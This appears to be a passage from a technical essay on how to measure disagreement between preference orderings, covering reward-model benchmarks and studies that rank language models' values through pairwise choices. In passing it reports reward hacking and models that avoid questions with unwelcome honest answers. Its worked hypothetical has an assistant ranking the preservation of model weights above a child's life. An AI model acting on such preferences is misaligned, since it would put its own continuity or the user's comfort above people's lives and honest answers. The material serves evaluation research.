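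*R-Align* (2026) studies this problem in generative reward models, which explain their verdicts in writing. Verdict accuracy correlated only weakly with the language models' performance after training. A stricter score that also checks the reasons, measured on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, had a correlation of 0.947 with the language models' average performance. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may well go wrong on new answers, so checking the reasons seems promising.

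The results are less encouraging for reward models meant to follow the preferences of individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between its own scores and best-of-N results, and 0.37 for PPO. For two other benchmarks, the figures range from 0.03 to 0.14. All these values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so these figures can't establish that one benchmark predicts better than another.

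### Which answers to test

Wen and colleagues found that testing a reward model on answers from the language model it will help to train didn't consistently improve predictions of the trained model's behaviour. When these answers replaced the original benchmark answers, the rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset's answers but low accuracy on the language model's own gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking. The findings probably differ because the two groups made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues varied how many labels were wrong, which should affect accuracy on all kinds of answers. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models on different kinds of answers, so the source of the test answers mattered much more.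 Developers who compare reward models from different sources are closer to this second case, so they have good reason to test on the language model's own answers.

The quality of the answers in each pair also matters. Wen and colleagues got the best predictions for best-of-N from pairs of a middling and a poor answer, while pairs of a very good and a middling answer worked better for PPO. They suggest that PPO pushes the language model further towards high-reward answers, so errors near the top of the ordering matter more.

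Accuracy predicts results slightly better when it is measured with more answers per prompt. With five answers instead of two, the rank correlation between accuracy and results rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the reported uncertainty in the two-answer figures, which is about 0.04. Five answers also take more work to rank than two. When Wen and colleagues held the number of human comparisons constant, extra answers still helped for best-of-N, though the benefit soon diminished, and they gave no significant advantage for PPO.

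The test prompts should resemble the ones used later, at least for PPO. When Wen and colleagues rewrote a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results steadily weakened. The correlation for best-of-N was less affected.

### Predicting the trained model directly

A different approach is to predict the trained language model itself. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, do this by combining language models that developers have already trained on other rewards. Suppose the new reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, and that π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for r₁ and r₂, with the same initial policy π₀ and the same penalty. The formula for the best policy under a penalty then gives

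log π = w₁·log π₁ + w₂·log π₂ + (1 − w₁ − w₂)·log π₀ + a constant for each prompt.

The weights w₁ and w₂ reflect the size of the rewards, so this method can detect differences that accuracy misses. It is exact only if the new reward is a combination of the old ones, and it predicts the best policy, which a real training run may not reach if the gaps between scores are small.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) argues for continuing to judge a reward function by its ordering. It measures how well a learned reward function ranks a large, varied set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. In the environments it considers, training a policy for each reward function would take a lot of computation, and finding the best policy would be infeasible. Its goal is also to find a reward function that agrees with the true one, whether or not it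 is good for training. This goal is reasonable if the reward function may be used in several ways, because one that ranks outputs correctly with only small gaps between their rewards is still ideal for best-of-N. A developer who has already chosen PPO would benefit more from a short trial run with the intended language model.

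## What do pairwise tests of an AI system's values show about its decisions?

Researchers also use pairwise questions to rank what AI systems prefer. The answers can be very consistent, and some of the resulting rankings are alarming. But many of the pairs are choices that no AI system will ever face, so a ranking that differs greatly from human rankings may have little effect on what the system does.

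### From forced choices to a ranking

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, the researchers described two events and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the events in both orders. They tested 23 language models, the newest from 2024.

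There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, too many to ask about them all. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection in which every outcome appears equally often. They then add pairs that look close, preferring outcomes with few comparisons so far. Their statistical model gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and sets the probability of choosing x over y at

Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

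where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the language model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. Sorting the outcomes by mean utility gives the ordering.

Because this procedure favours close calls, one has to calculate the normalised Kendall distance between two systems by comparing their fitted orderings over all the pairs, not by taking the share of tested pairs on which they differ.

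In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle of preferences, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. The fitted utilities also implied that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, although the model may answer that it does not have this preference when asked directly.

The study also compares a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger language model played six assembly members, with profiles drawn from US census data. Llama agreed with the assembly on 73.2 per cent of test pairs before training on the assembly's preferences, and on 90.6 per cent afterwards. The 27 per cent disagreement before training therefore measures how far Llama was from the larger model's portrayal of Americans.

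### Would the system ever face the choice?

Pairwise tests include choices that a language model is unlikely to face in actual use, such as one between a kayak and a fall in global poverty. Other choices are closer to real work, such as whether to spend three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics or one hour on an essay about Hume, but the user normally decides which task to set and can ask for both.

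Mazeika and colleagues also tested choices among more than two options. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, the two matched just over 60 per cent of the time. This is far above chance if there are many paintings, but nearly four in ten answers still differed from the top-ranked option.

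As with reward models, predictions can be good for pairs but much worse for long menus. If the top option of 20 won each of its 19 comparisons independently 97.5 per cent of the time, it would win all of them only 62 per cent of the time. Some of the wrong predictions may be near-ties, where the choice matters little.

Llama 3.1 8B's open answers matched its own highest-ranked option 36.6 per cent of the time before training on the assembly's preferences and 30.0 per cent afterwards. Training removed about two-thirds of the model's pairwise disagreement with the assembly, but its new ranking still predicted its open answers poorly.

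### One pair and two systems

One of the study's example prompts asks the model to choose between saving OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from permanent deletion and saving a child from terminal illness. Suppose a person ranks saving the child first among the 500 outcomes and saving the weights 200th. Compare two imaginary systems:

- System X puts the weights first, and so many other outcomes in a different order that it reverses half of all pairs.
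- System Y also puts the weights first but otherwise keeps the person's ranking. This reverses 199 pairs, or 0.16 per cent.

X and Y both work as office assistants, drafting letters and correcting spreadsheets. If none of the 500 outcomes depends on how they do this work, the rankings give no reason to expect X, Y and an assistant with the person's ranking to do it differently, even though X's distance is 50 per cent.

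Suppose that one of these assistants manages a hospital's electricity. During a power cut, it can supply either the equipment for a child's life-saving treatment or the server with the only copy of the weights. Both X and Y would choose the server. For Y, this is the only one of the 199 reversed pairs that ever affects a choice.

If such a decision came up once in ten million, and no other reversed pair affected a choice, the choice disagreement would be 0.00001 per cent for both systems. A service that makes ten million decisions a day would still face this one about once a day, and each wrong choice could kill someone. Measuring choice disagreement corrects the impression that X is much more dangerous than Y, but it makes both look safe.

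If there were a third option, such as using a spare generator to power both machines, all three rankings would presumably put it first. The reversed pair would then affect the choice only when the generator was missing.

### Ranking values from dilemmas

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the choices into more detailed situations. Its method, LitmusValues, ranks 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, by how a model resolves 3,000 dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and labelled each action with the values that support it. When a model picks an action, the values supporting that action "win" against those supporting the other. The wins determine an Elo rating for each value, as in chess.

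The ranking of values based on the models' choices in dilemmas was very different from the ranking based on their answers to direct questions. When Chiu and colleagues asked the models directly which of two values was more important, the rank correlation between the resulting order and the order from the dilemmas was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For both models, privacy ranked first in the dilemmas but 14th in the direct answers.

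These dilemmas are more like decisions that an AI system might face, but each still offers only two actions. In one, an AI writing teacher instructed to comment only on technique finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to alert a human overseer, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. A real teacher could also mark the essay and privately tell the student where to find help. If the test had offered this option, all four models might have chosen it, despite ranking care and privacy differently.

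A ranking of values doesn't rank the possible actions. If truthfulness supports one action, and protection and collaboration support the other, the order of the three values doesn't settle the choice.

Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the values predict risky behaviour. Within the dilemmas, power seeking was 0.22 times as likely when truthfulness supported the chosen action as when it didn't, and 2.89 times as likely when creativity did. This is weak evidence that the values predict such behaviour, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the same actions for both values and risks, and an action labelled truthful will rarely also be labelled deceptive.

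HarmBench, a separate test of whether attackers can get harmful answers from a model, provides better evidence. Across 28 models, the ratings of six values had a significant rank correlation with the HarmBench score, where a higher score means safer behaviour:

| Value | Correlation with safety score |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
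| Sustainability | −0.55 |

With 16 values, we would expect about one significant result by chance, so finding six suggests a real connection. But many of the 28 models belong to the same families, so they provide weaker evidence than 28 unrelated models would. Stricter safety training might also raise both the priority of privacy and the rate of refusals, without either causing the other. And we can't use a correlation across models to predict which requests a particular model will refuse.

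### Adding a third answer

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the LitmusValues comparison with 24 models and also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked directly about pairs of values, the models gave one of these answers 48 to 100 per cent of the time, so forcing a choice had hidden a great deal of indifference and uncertainty.

Excluding neutral answers to the direct questions made the stated ranking a better predictor of forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Part of the apparent gap between models' stated preferences and their choices therefore came from making them answer questions on which they had no clear preference.

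When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models, such as versions of Mistral 3 8B, were neutral in nearly every dilemma, so they made too few choices for a reliable ranking. These results are the most direct evidence that a third answer often displaces both of the original two. However, a system that answers "Depends" must still do something when it has to act, even if that means asking for more information.

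In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout simplified medical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They also asked for the probability of illness, then estimated the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that would best explain the decisions. The models were fairly consistent, but the penalties they reported when asked did not match those implied by their decisions.

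As with policies whose results are uncertain, the order of the outcomes isn't enough to determine a system's choices here. Suppose two systems both assign a penalty of 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a deferral, but the first assigns 5 to a missed illness and the second assigns 10. They rank the outcomes identically. If they can't defer, the first diagnoses the illness when its probability is above 17 per cent and the second when it is above 9 per cent, so they disagree about patients in between. If they can defer, both defer patients whose probability of illness is between 10 and 17 per cent, but they now disagree about patients between 5 and 10 per cent, whom the first declares healthy and the second defers.

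### Choices with consequences

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier studies for using unrealistic outcomes and for letting models choose without facing the consequences. They asked 20 models to choose between two tasks at a time, and each model had to start on the one it picked. Some pairs were questions to answer, and others came from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations.

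The models had strong preferences. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would find unwelcome. The estimated effect of −310 Elo points implies that they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. More capable models also chose more consistently, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for hypothetical outcomes.

Most assistants do not choose between two users' questions. When a user asks something with an unwelcome answer, the assistant can answer frankly, soften the answer or refuse, and Wang and colleagues did not measure that choice. The choices they tested are closer to those of an agent that takes jobs from a queue. But a queue may hold dozens of jobs, so the agent could pick its favourite kind most of the time.

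When the models chose between questions, nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure", which the researchers wrote to elicit the kind of text models produce when free to write anything. If a set of options included a leisure question, most models would probably choose it, however they ranked the other nine categories. Real users rarely ask such questions, so in practice the order of the other nine would matter more.

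Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a ranking affects how well a model works. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices between pairs. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Other language models judged pairs of texts without seeing the sponsor's promise:

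| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Clear effect, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| With or without urging to do well | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could clearly write better or worse, but the promised outcome made no reliable difference to how well they wrote. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in pairwise tests are not evidence that these preferences motivate a model elsewhere.

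This is a good reason to doubt that the rankings act as goals, but it does not show that the models would choose differently between the outcomes themselves. In each prompt, the sponsor has already fixed the outcome, and the model chooses only whether to write a better or a worse text. Most of the outcomes were lives saved, which are presumably better than nothing, so a system that simply wanted the best available result would try to win whether the outcome ranked high or low. The ranking predicts a difference only if the system would rather avoid effort, or if the low-ranked outcome is worse than no outcome at all. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, the texts were worse, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written for no cause.

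Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice on donations, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. We would expect a ranking to be most useful for donation advice, because that advice is a choice between the things ranked.

Rankings and trade-offs may also change when other players are involved. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' preferences estimated from one-off questions with those estimated from strategic games. The questions implied more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than the choices in the games did.

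None of these studies computes choice disagreement between an AI system and people over menus drawn from the system's real decisions, and no other study appears to have done so. The natural method would be to sample whole menus, but an assistant's options are rarely written down. Researchers would have to record the situations where the assistant acted, work out what else it could have done, and ask people to choose from the same options.

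### Wording, order and language

All these estimates depend on how researchers ask the question, but Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little across seven languages, different phrasings and different labels for the options. Placing the questions after long software-engineering logs also had little effect.

Two preference orderings can correlate highly over hundreds of outcomes and still rank close outcomes in opposite order. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested five newer models in Korean and English on 18 trade-offs between two values, such as order and flexibility. Depending on the model, two to five of the 18 choices reversed between languages. The trade-offs were designed to be difficult, so we would expect more reversals than in a list with outcomes as different as asteroid impacts and kayaks. But people most want to know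 a system's values when the trade-offs are difficult.

Option order causes a different problem, because a model with no clear preference may always pick the first option, or always the second. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which turns this pattern into a 50–50 split, which they interpret as indifference. Averaging does make the answers fit a utility model better, but a real decision presents the options in only one order. Two systems that always pick the first option would make the same choice every time, but their averaged answers would imply that they agree only half the time.

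Researchers also disagree about how forcing a choice affects the results. *GYROval* (2026) cites one group that found models' survey answers became almost random once the group corrected for order and labels, and another that found cultural differences became stronger when models could answer freely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) warns that the answer format of a safety test may change its conclusion, such as whether a model is socially biased.

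Context can also change a choice without any fault in the test. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) had models choose whether to buy a premium product. On average, they were more than twice as likely to buy it when the prompt suggested pleasure, for example by calling the purchase a special treat, as when it suggested practical use. No single ranking of the premium product and the alternative can describe both choices. This change is appropriate if the shopper wants different things on different occasions, and it means that an outcome such as "buy the premium product" is too vague to have a single place in a ranking.

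Rankings may be more dependable when the test resembles the decision. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on investment choices and found that their choices were almost perfectly transitive and depended on the economic content of a menu, not on its irrelevant features. An open model fine-tuned towards a chosen risk tolerance made choices that closely matched that target. An investment assistant would face similar menus at work, so its results on this kind of test are a better guide to its decisions than a ranking of kayaks and asteroid impacts would be.

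## What if the menus are unknown or will change?

Choice disagreement depends on the menu distribution, and an evaluator often has only a record of past menus. P and Q lead to the same choice whenever dish 1, 2 or 3 is available, so if a canteen has always served at least one of these, the choice disagreement calculated from its past menus is zero. If a supplier closes and all three dishes disappear, P and Q lead to different choices from every remaining menu of two or more dishes, although neither ordering has changed. An evaluator who had also calculated the Kendall distance, which is 47 per cent, would have known before the closure that the orderings differ a great deal somewhere.

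### When the reachable outcomes change

Menus can also grow. Ana and Carla disagree only about the taxi, so they always make the same choices in a town without taxis, but they may choose differently once a taxi firm opens. An AI system that gains abilities or permissions can also reach new outcomes. The imaginary assistants X and Y, which rank saving model weights above saving a child, could act on that ranking only after someone put them in charge of a hospital's electricity.

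Comparing whole orderings covers a new outcome only if both orderings already include it, and the position of an outcome that was never reachable in training may be close to arbitrary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers a reward function learned in one environment and used in another. If the two environments have very different reachable states, there can be no guarantee about the result, because the learned rewards depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

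A change in what actions do can be enough to make two reward functions disagree about which action is best. Suppose pressing a button leads to A or B with equal probability, and leaving it alone is worth 4 under both functions. The first function gives 10 for A and 0 for B, and the second gives 0 for A and 10 for B. Pressing is worth 5 on average under both, so both rank it above leaving the button alone. If the button later always leads to A, pressing is worth 10 under the first function and 0 under the second, so only the first still ranks it higher. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that reward functions that are equivalent in one environment can be as far apart as possible in another. A distance that tracks regret closely in one environment therefore can't guarantee low regret in all of them.

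Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating STARC distances with the dynamics of the environment where the reward function will be used. This is sensible if that environment already exists. Otherwise, a distance that ignores the dynamics may be the only option, though they note that its guarantees are weaker. Gleave and colleagues found that a low EPIC distance in a training maze also predicted good results in a test maze that was not used to learn the reward functions. They included impossible transitions in EPIC for this kind of use, a choice that Wulfe and colleagues criticised.

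### Rare menus

A menu that occurs once in 10,000 decisions has a 4 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 400. Comparing whole orderings will reveal any discordant pair on a menu, however rarely the menu occurs.

But one dangerous pair hardly changes the Kendall distance, so the list of discordant pairs is more useful here than their number. A person could check System Y's 199 discordant pairs for dangerous ones in an afternoon. System X has about 62,000, so the evaluator would first need to decide which outcomes matter most.

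### Is counting pairs neutral?

It is tempting to think that someone who knows nothing about the menus should count all pairs equally. As Baldiga and Green show, however, this amounts to assuming that every decision is between exactly two outcomes and that all pairs are equally likely. Other assumptions seem just as neutral and give different results:

| Assumption about the menus | P and Q differ | P and R differ |
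|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally likely, no larger menus | 47% | 2% |
| All menus equally likely | 12% | 25% |
| All sizes from 2 to 10 equally likely, and all menus of the same size | 12% | 41% |

R is closer to P under the first assumption, but Q is closer under the other two. An evaluator who knows nothing about the menus has no reason to prefer any of the three assumptions, and one who knows that most decisions involve more than two options can rule out the first.

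Uncertainty about menus explains why people want an ordering. Baldiga and Green suggest this as one justification for the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that a group's choices follow from an ordering. Lu and Boutilier (2010), in *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, give the example of a hiring committee that doesn't know which candidates will accept an offer. If the committee agrees on a ranking, it can work down the list until someone accepts.

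This doesn't mean that the committee should find its ranking by counting pairs. Lu and Boutilier assume that each candidate is available independently with the same probability, and look for the ranking whose picks disagree with the fewest voters on average. They prove that this ranking also minimises the total Kendall distance to the votes if that probability is low enough. For ten candidates and five voters, their condition requires it to be below about 1 in 2,000. Almost every menu that offers a choice then has exactly two candidates, which is the kind of situation where counting pairs gives the right ranking. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so counting pairs may also work when candidates are available more often.

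When most candidates are available, counting pairs can produce almost twice as many disagreements as necessary. Take 199 voters, in a version of Lu and Boutilier's example:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 50 | c, b, a, d |
| 50 | d, b, a, c |
| 99 | a, b, c, d |

Candidate b beats each of the others in a two-way vote, so Kemeny's method ranks b first. But b is nobody's favourite, so when all four candidates are available, choosing b differs from what all 199 voters would choose, while choosing a would differ for only 100.

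Using scores can remove the need to know the menu distribution. In one version of the model in *Rank Aggregation by Dissatisfaction Minimisation in the Unavailable Candidate Model* (2021), each voter gives each candidate a fixed score, and a voter's dissatisfaction is the gap between that voter's scores for their favorite available candidate and the candidate picked. The best pick from any menu is then the available candidate with the highest total score, so ranking candidates by total score is optimal whatever the menus are. This solves the committee's problem if the scores are meaningful, but how often two given orderings will lead to different choices still depends on the menus.

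### Advantages of counting every pair

Uniform pair counting isn't neutral, but it has practical advantages. One is that it counts every reversal, so a distance of zero means two orderings agree on every menu of the listed outcomes, including menus nobody has thought of. A choice disagreement of zero doesn't guarantee this, because it reflects only the menus used to calculate it.

Kendall distances are also easier to compare across uses. If two hospitals with different menus test the same system, they may measure different amounts of choice disagreement, but they should get the same Kendall distance if they use the same outcomes and reference ordering. Kendall distance also gives every tested pair equal weight, whereas weighting pairs by expected use can reduce the effective sample size to a small fraction of the pairs tested.

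Perhaps the most important advantage of equal weights is that a developer can't choose the weights after seeing the results. A developer who could choose the menu distribution could report any choice disagreement between P and Q from 0 to 100 per cent. Even with equal weights, though, the developer can still change the result by choosing the outcomes. Adding the same ninety dishes in the same order to the bottom of both P and Q would leave the number of discordant pairs at 21 but reduce the normalised Kendall distance from 47 to 0.4 per cent. An evaluator should therefore fix both the weights and the list of outcomes in advance.

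### Recovering an ordering from choices between pairs

Another argument for pairs is that they can be enough to discover a whole preference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, consider an experimenter who repeatedly draws two alternatives at random and asks a subject, who sometimes makes mistakes, to choose one. The experimenter then selects, from a set of possible preferences, the one that contradicts the smallest share of the observed choices. This share is a version of the Kendall distance.

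They prove that this estimate converges to the subject's true preference as the number of choices grows. The main conditions are:

- The subject is more likely to choose the preferred alternative than the other one, whichever pair comes up.
- The experimenter draws the alternatives independently, every region of the space of alternatives has some chance of being sampled, and exact indifference has probability zero.
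- The preferences are complete and continuous, and any pair that the subject weakly prefers one way has pairs arbitrarily close to it with a strict preference in that direction. This rules out whole regions of indifference.
- The set of possible preferences is closed, meaning that it includes the limit of any convergent sequence of its members.

The space of alternatives must also satisfy some technical conditions, which common economic applications meet. The experimenter doesn't need to know how often the subject makes mistakes or how likely each pair is to be drawn. If the subject prefers x to y and chooses x 60 per cent of the time, a preference that ranks them correctly will contradict 40 per cent of those choices on average, and one that reverses them will contradict 60 per cent. The true preference therefore contradicts the fewest choices on average.

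Without the last condition, a preference could fit all the data and still be wrong. Chambers and colleagues show that even when a subject makes no mistakes, a sequence of preferences can match every observed choice but converge to complete indifference as the experiment grows.

They also bound the number of choices needed when the set of possible preferences isn't too rich. The technical requirement is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of pairs for which the possible preferences can produce every combination of answers. To get within a chosen distance of the truth with probability 1 − δ, the experimenter then needs a number of choices at most proportional to

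(1/r²) × ln(1/δ).

The true preference is expected to match more choices than any preference outside that distance, and r is the smallest such difference. Halving r quadruples the bound, while raising the confidence from 95 to 99.75 per cent only doubles it.

The theorem applies to continuous spaces, such as lotteries or amounts of goods, but not to a finite list of outcomes, which has no nearby alternatives. For a finite list, asking about every pair often enough will almost certainly reveal the correct order if the answers are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. A language model that usually picks whichever option is presented first may violate the second condition.

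So choices between pairs can reveal enough to predict choices from larger menus, as long as the subject applies the same preference to both. This is a reason to collect pairwise data. But an evaluator who has recovered two orderings can compare the choices they imply from any menu, so this doesn't justify using the Kendall distance to decide which ordering will lead to more disagreement.

### Worst cases over many menus

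An evaluator who doesn't trust any one menu distribution could look for the worst case, but this is uninformative if all distributions are allowed. If two orderings differ on any pair, the worst case is a distribution in which that pair is always the menu, so the choice disagreement is 1. By this measure, Q and R are equally far from P.

Restricting the family of distributions can make the worst case useful. Suppose all menus of the same size are equally likely, and menus have between two and five dishes. The choice disagreement is then an average of the figures for these four sizes, so it can't exceed the largest figure, which is 47 per cent for Q (with two dishes) and 22 per cent for R (with five). If menus have between five and eight dishes, the worst cases are 8 per cent for Q and 62 per cent for R.

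A similar restriction matters for reward functions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A simplified reward that leaves out the kitchen never reverses the order of two cleaning plans, though it ties some plans that the true reward does not.

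This changes if the robot can act at random. The robot could clean the kitchen and toss a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom too. This plan is worth 1.5 on average by the true reward and 0.5 by the simplified one. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 by both, so the two rewards rank these plans in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that if all randomised policies are possible, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them values all policies equally. For any finite set of policies, some other pairs are not hackable either.

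Some comparisons hold under a wide range of weights. Nishimura and Ok note that Ben's preferences are closer to Ana's than Dora's are, whatever weights one gives the four ways of getting to work. (Their footnote reverses the inequality.) In their example with five outcomes, swapping the top two matters more than swapping the bottom two unless the bottom two together have at least eight times the weight of the top two. These weights apply to outcomes, but one can examine weights on menus in the same way.

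Ben and Carla both differ from Ana on the three menus that include the taxi but not the train. Ben also differs from her when the only options are the bicycle and the bus, and Carla differs from her whenever the train and the taxi are both available. So Carla differs from Ana more often than Ben does if the train and the taxi are available together more often than the bicycle and the bus are the only options. Someone who knows the town could probably judge this without estimating the probabilities of all eleven menus.

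### When only some of the menus are unknown

Often the evaluator has good data on most decisions and expects a minority to be new. Let d be the choice disagreement on the known menus and h the share of future menus that are unknown. At worst, the orderings differ on all the unknown menus, so

choice disagreement ≤ (1 − h)d + h.

At best, the two orderings agree on all the unknown menus, and the disagreement is (1 − h)d. In the canteen with three menus, d is 5 per cent for R and 0 for Q. If 10 per cent of future menus are unknown, R will differ from P on between 4.5 and 14.5 per cent of menus, and Q on between 0 and 10 per cent. These ranges overlap, so Q might differ from P more often than R does. This can be ruled out only if h is less than about 4.8 per cent, because R's disagreement on the known menus is then greater than the most the unknown menus could add for Q.

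A little knowledge about the new menus can narrow the ranges. If at least 80 per cent of them will include dish 1, 2 or 3, Q will differ from P on at most 2 per cent of all menus.

The bound is a special case of a result derived in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026). When a share ε of cases can come from any distribution, the worst average loss is 1 − ε times the average loss in the known cases, plus ε times the largest possible loss. For choice disagreement, the loss is 1 when the choices differ and 0 when they agree.

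If the loss is the harm done by a different choice, it may have no upper limit, and the bound is then infinite. The paper's method keeps the bound finite by considering arbitrary changes only within a region that contains most of the probability and separately bounding the contribution from outside it. This requires an assumption about how extreme the losses outside the region can be, which is hard to justify for the rare disasters that worry evaluators most.

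The bound also assumes that the known menus keep their relative frequencies. If the new menus replace only those on which the orderings agree, the limit rises to d + h, or 15 per cent for R in the example. The difference is small here, and an error in h could easily matter more. One can estimate h from the share of last month's menus that had never occurred before, but this is unreliable if the system is about to gain new abilities.

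### What an evaluator should report

No single number covers all of this. A useful report would state which menus the evaluator assumed and where they came from, and give the choice disagreement with its interval. It would then give separate results for rare and newly reachable menus, and the Kendall distance beside them. For the canteen with three menus, using the earlier sample of 400, it might look like this:

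| Result | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|
| Choice disagreement on sampled menus (95% interval) | 0% (0–1%) | 5% (3.3–7.6%) |
| Upper limit if 10% of future menus are unknown | 11% | 17% |
| Rare menus: dishes 1 and 2 both available | 0% | 100% |
| New menus: dishes 1, 2 and 3 all missing | 100% | 0% |
| Normalised Kendall distance | 47% | 2% |

The upper limits use the top of each interval, so they allow for sampling error as well as unknown menus. The evaluator should choose the menu distribution before seeing the results. Rare and new menus need their own rows because an average would hide the rare ones, and nobody knows how much weight to give the new ones. Describing what each ordering picks from these menus would also help, since a wrong choice about lunch and a wrong choice about a hospital's electricity each count as one disagreement.

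If possible, the evaluator should publish both orderings along with the sampled menus. A reader who expects different menus could then calculate the choice disagreement for those.
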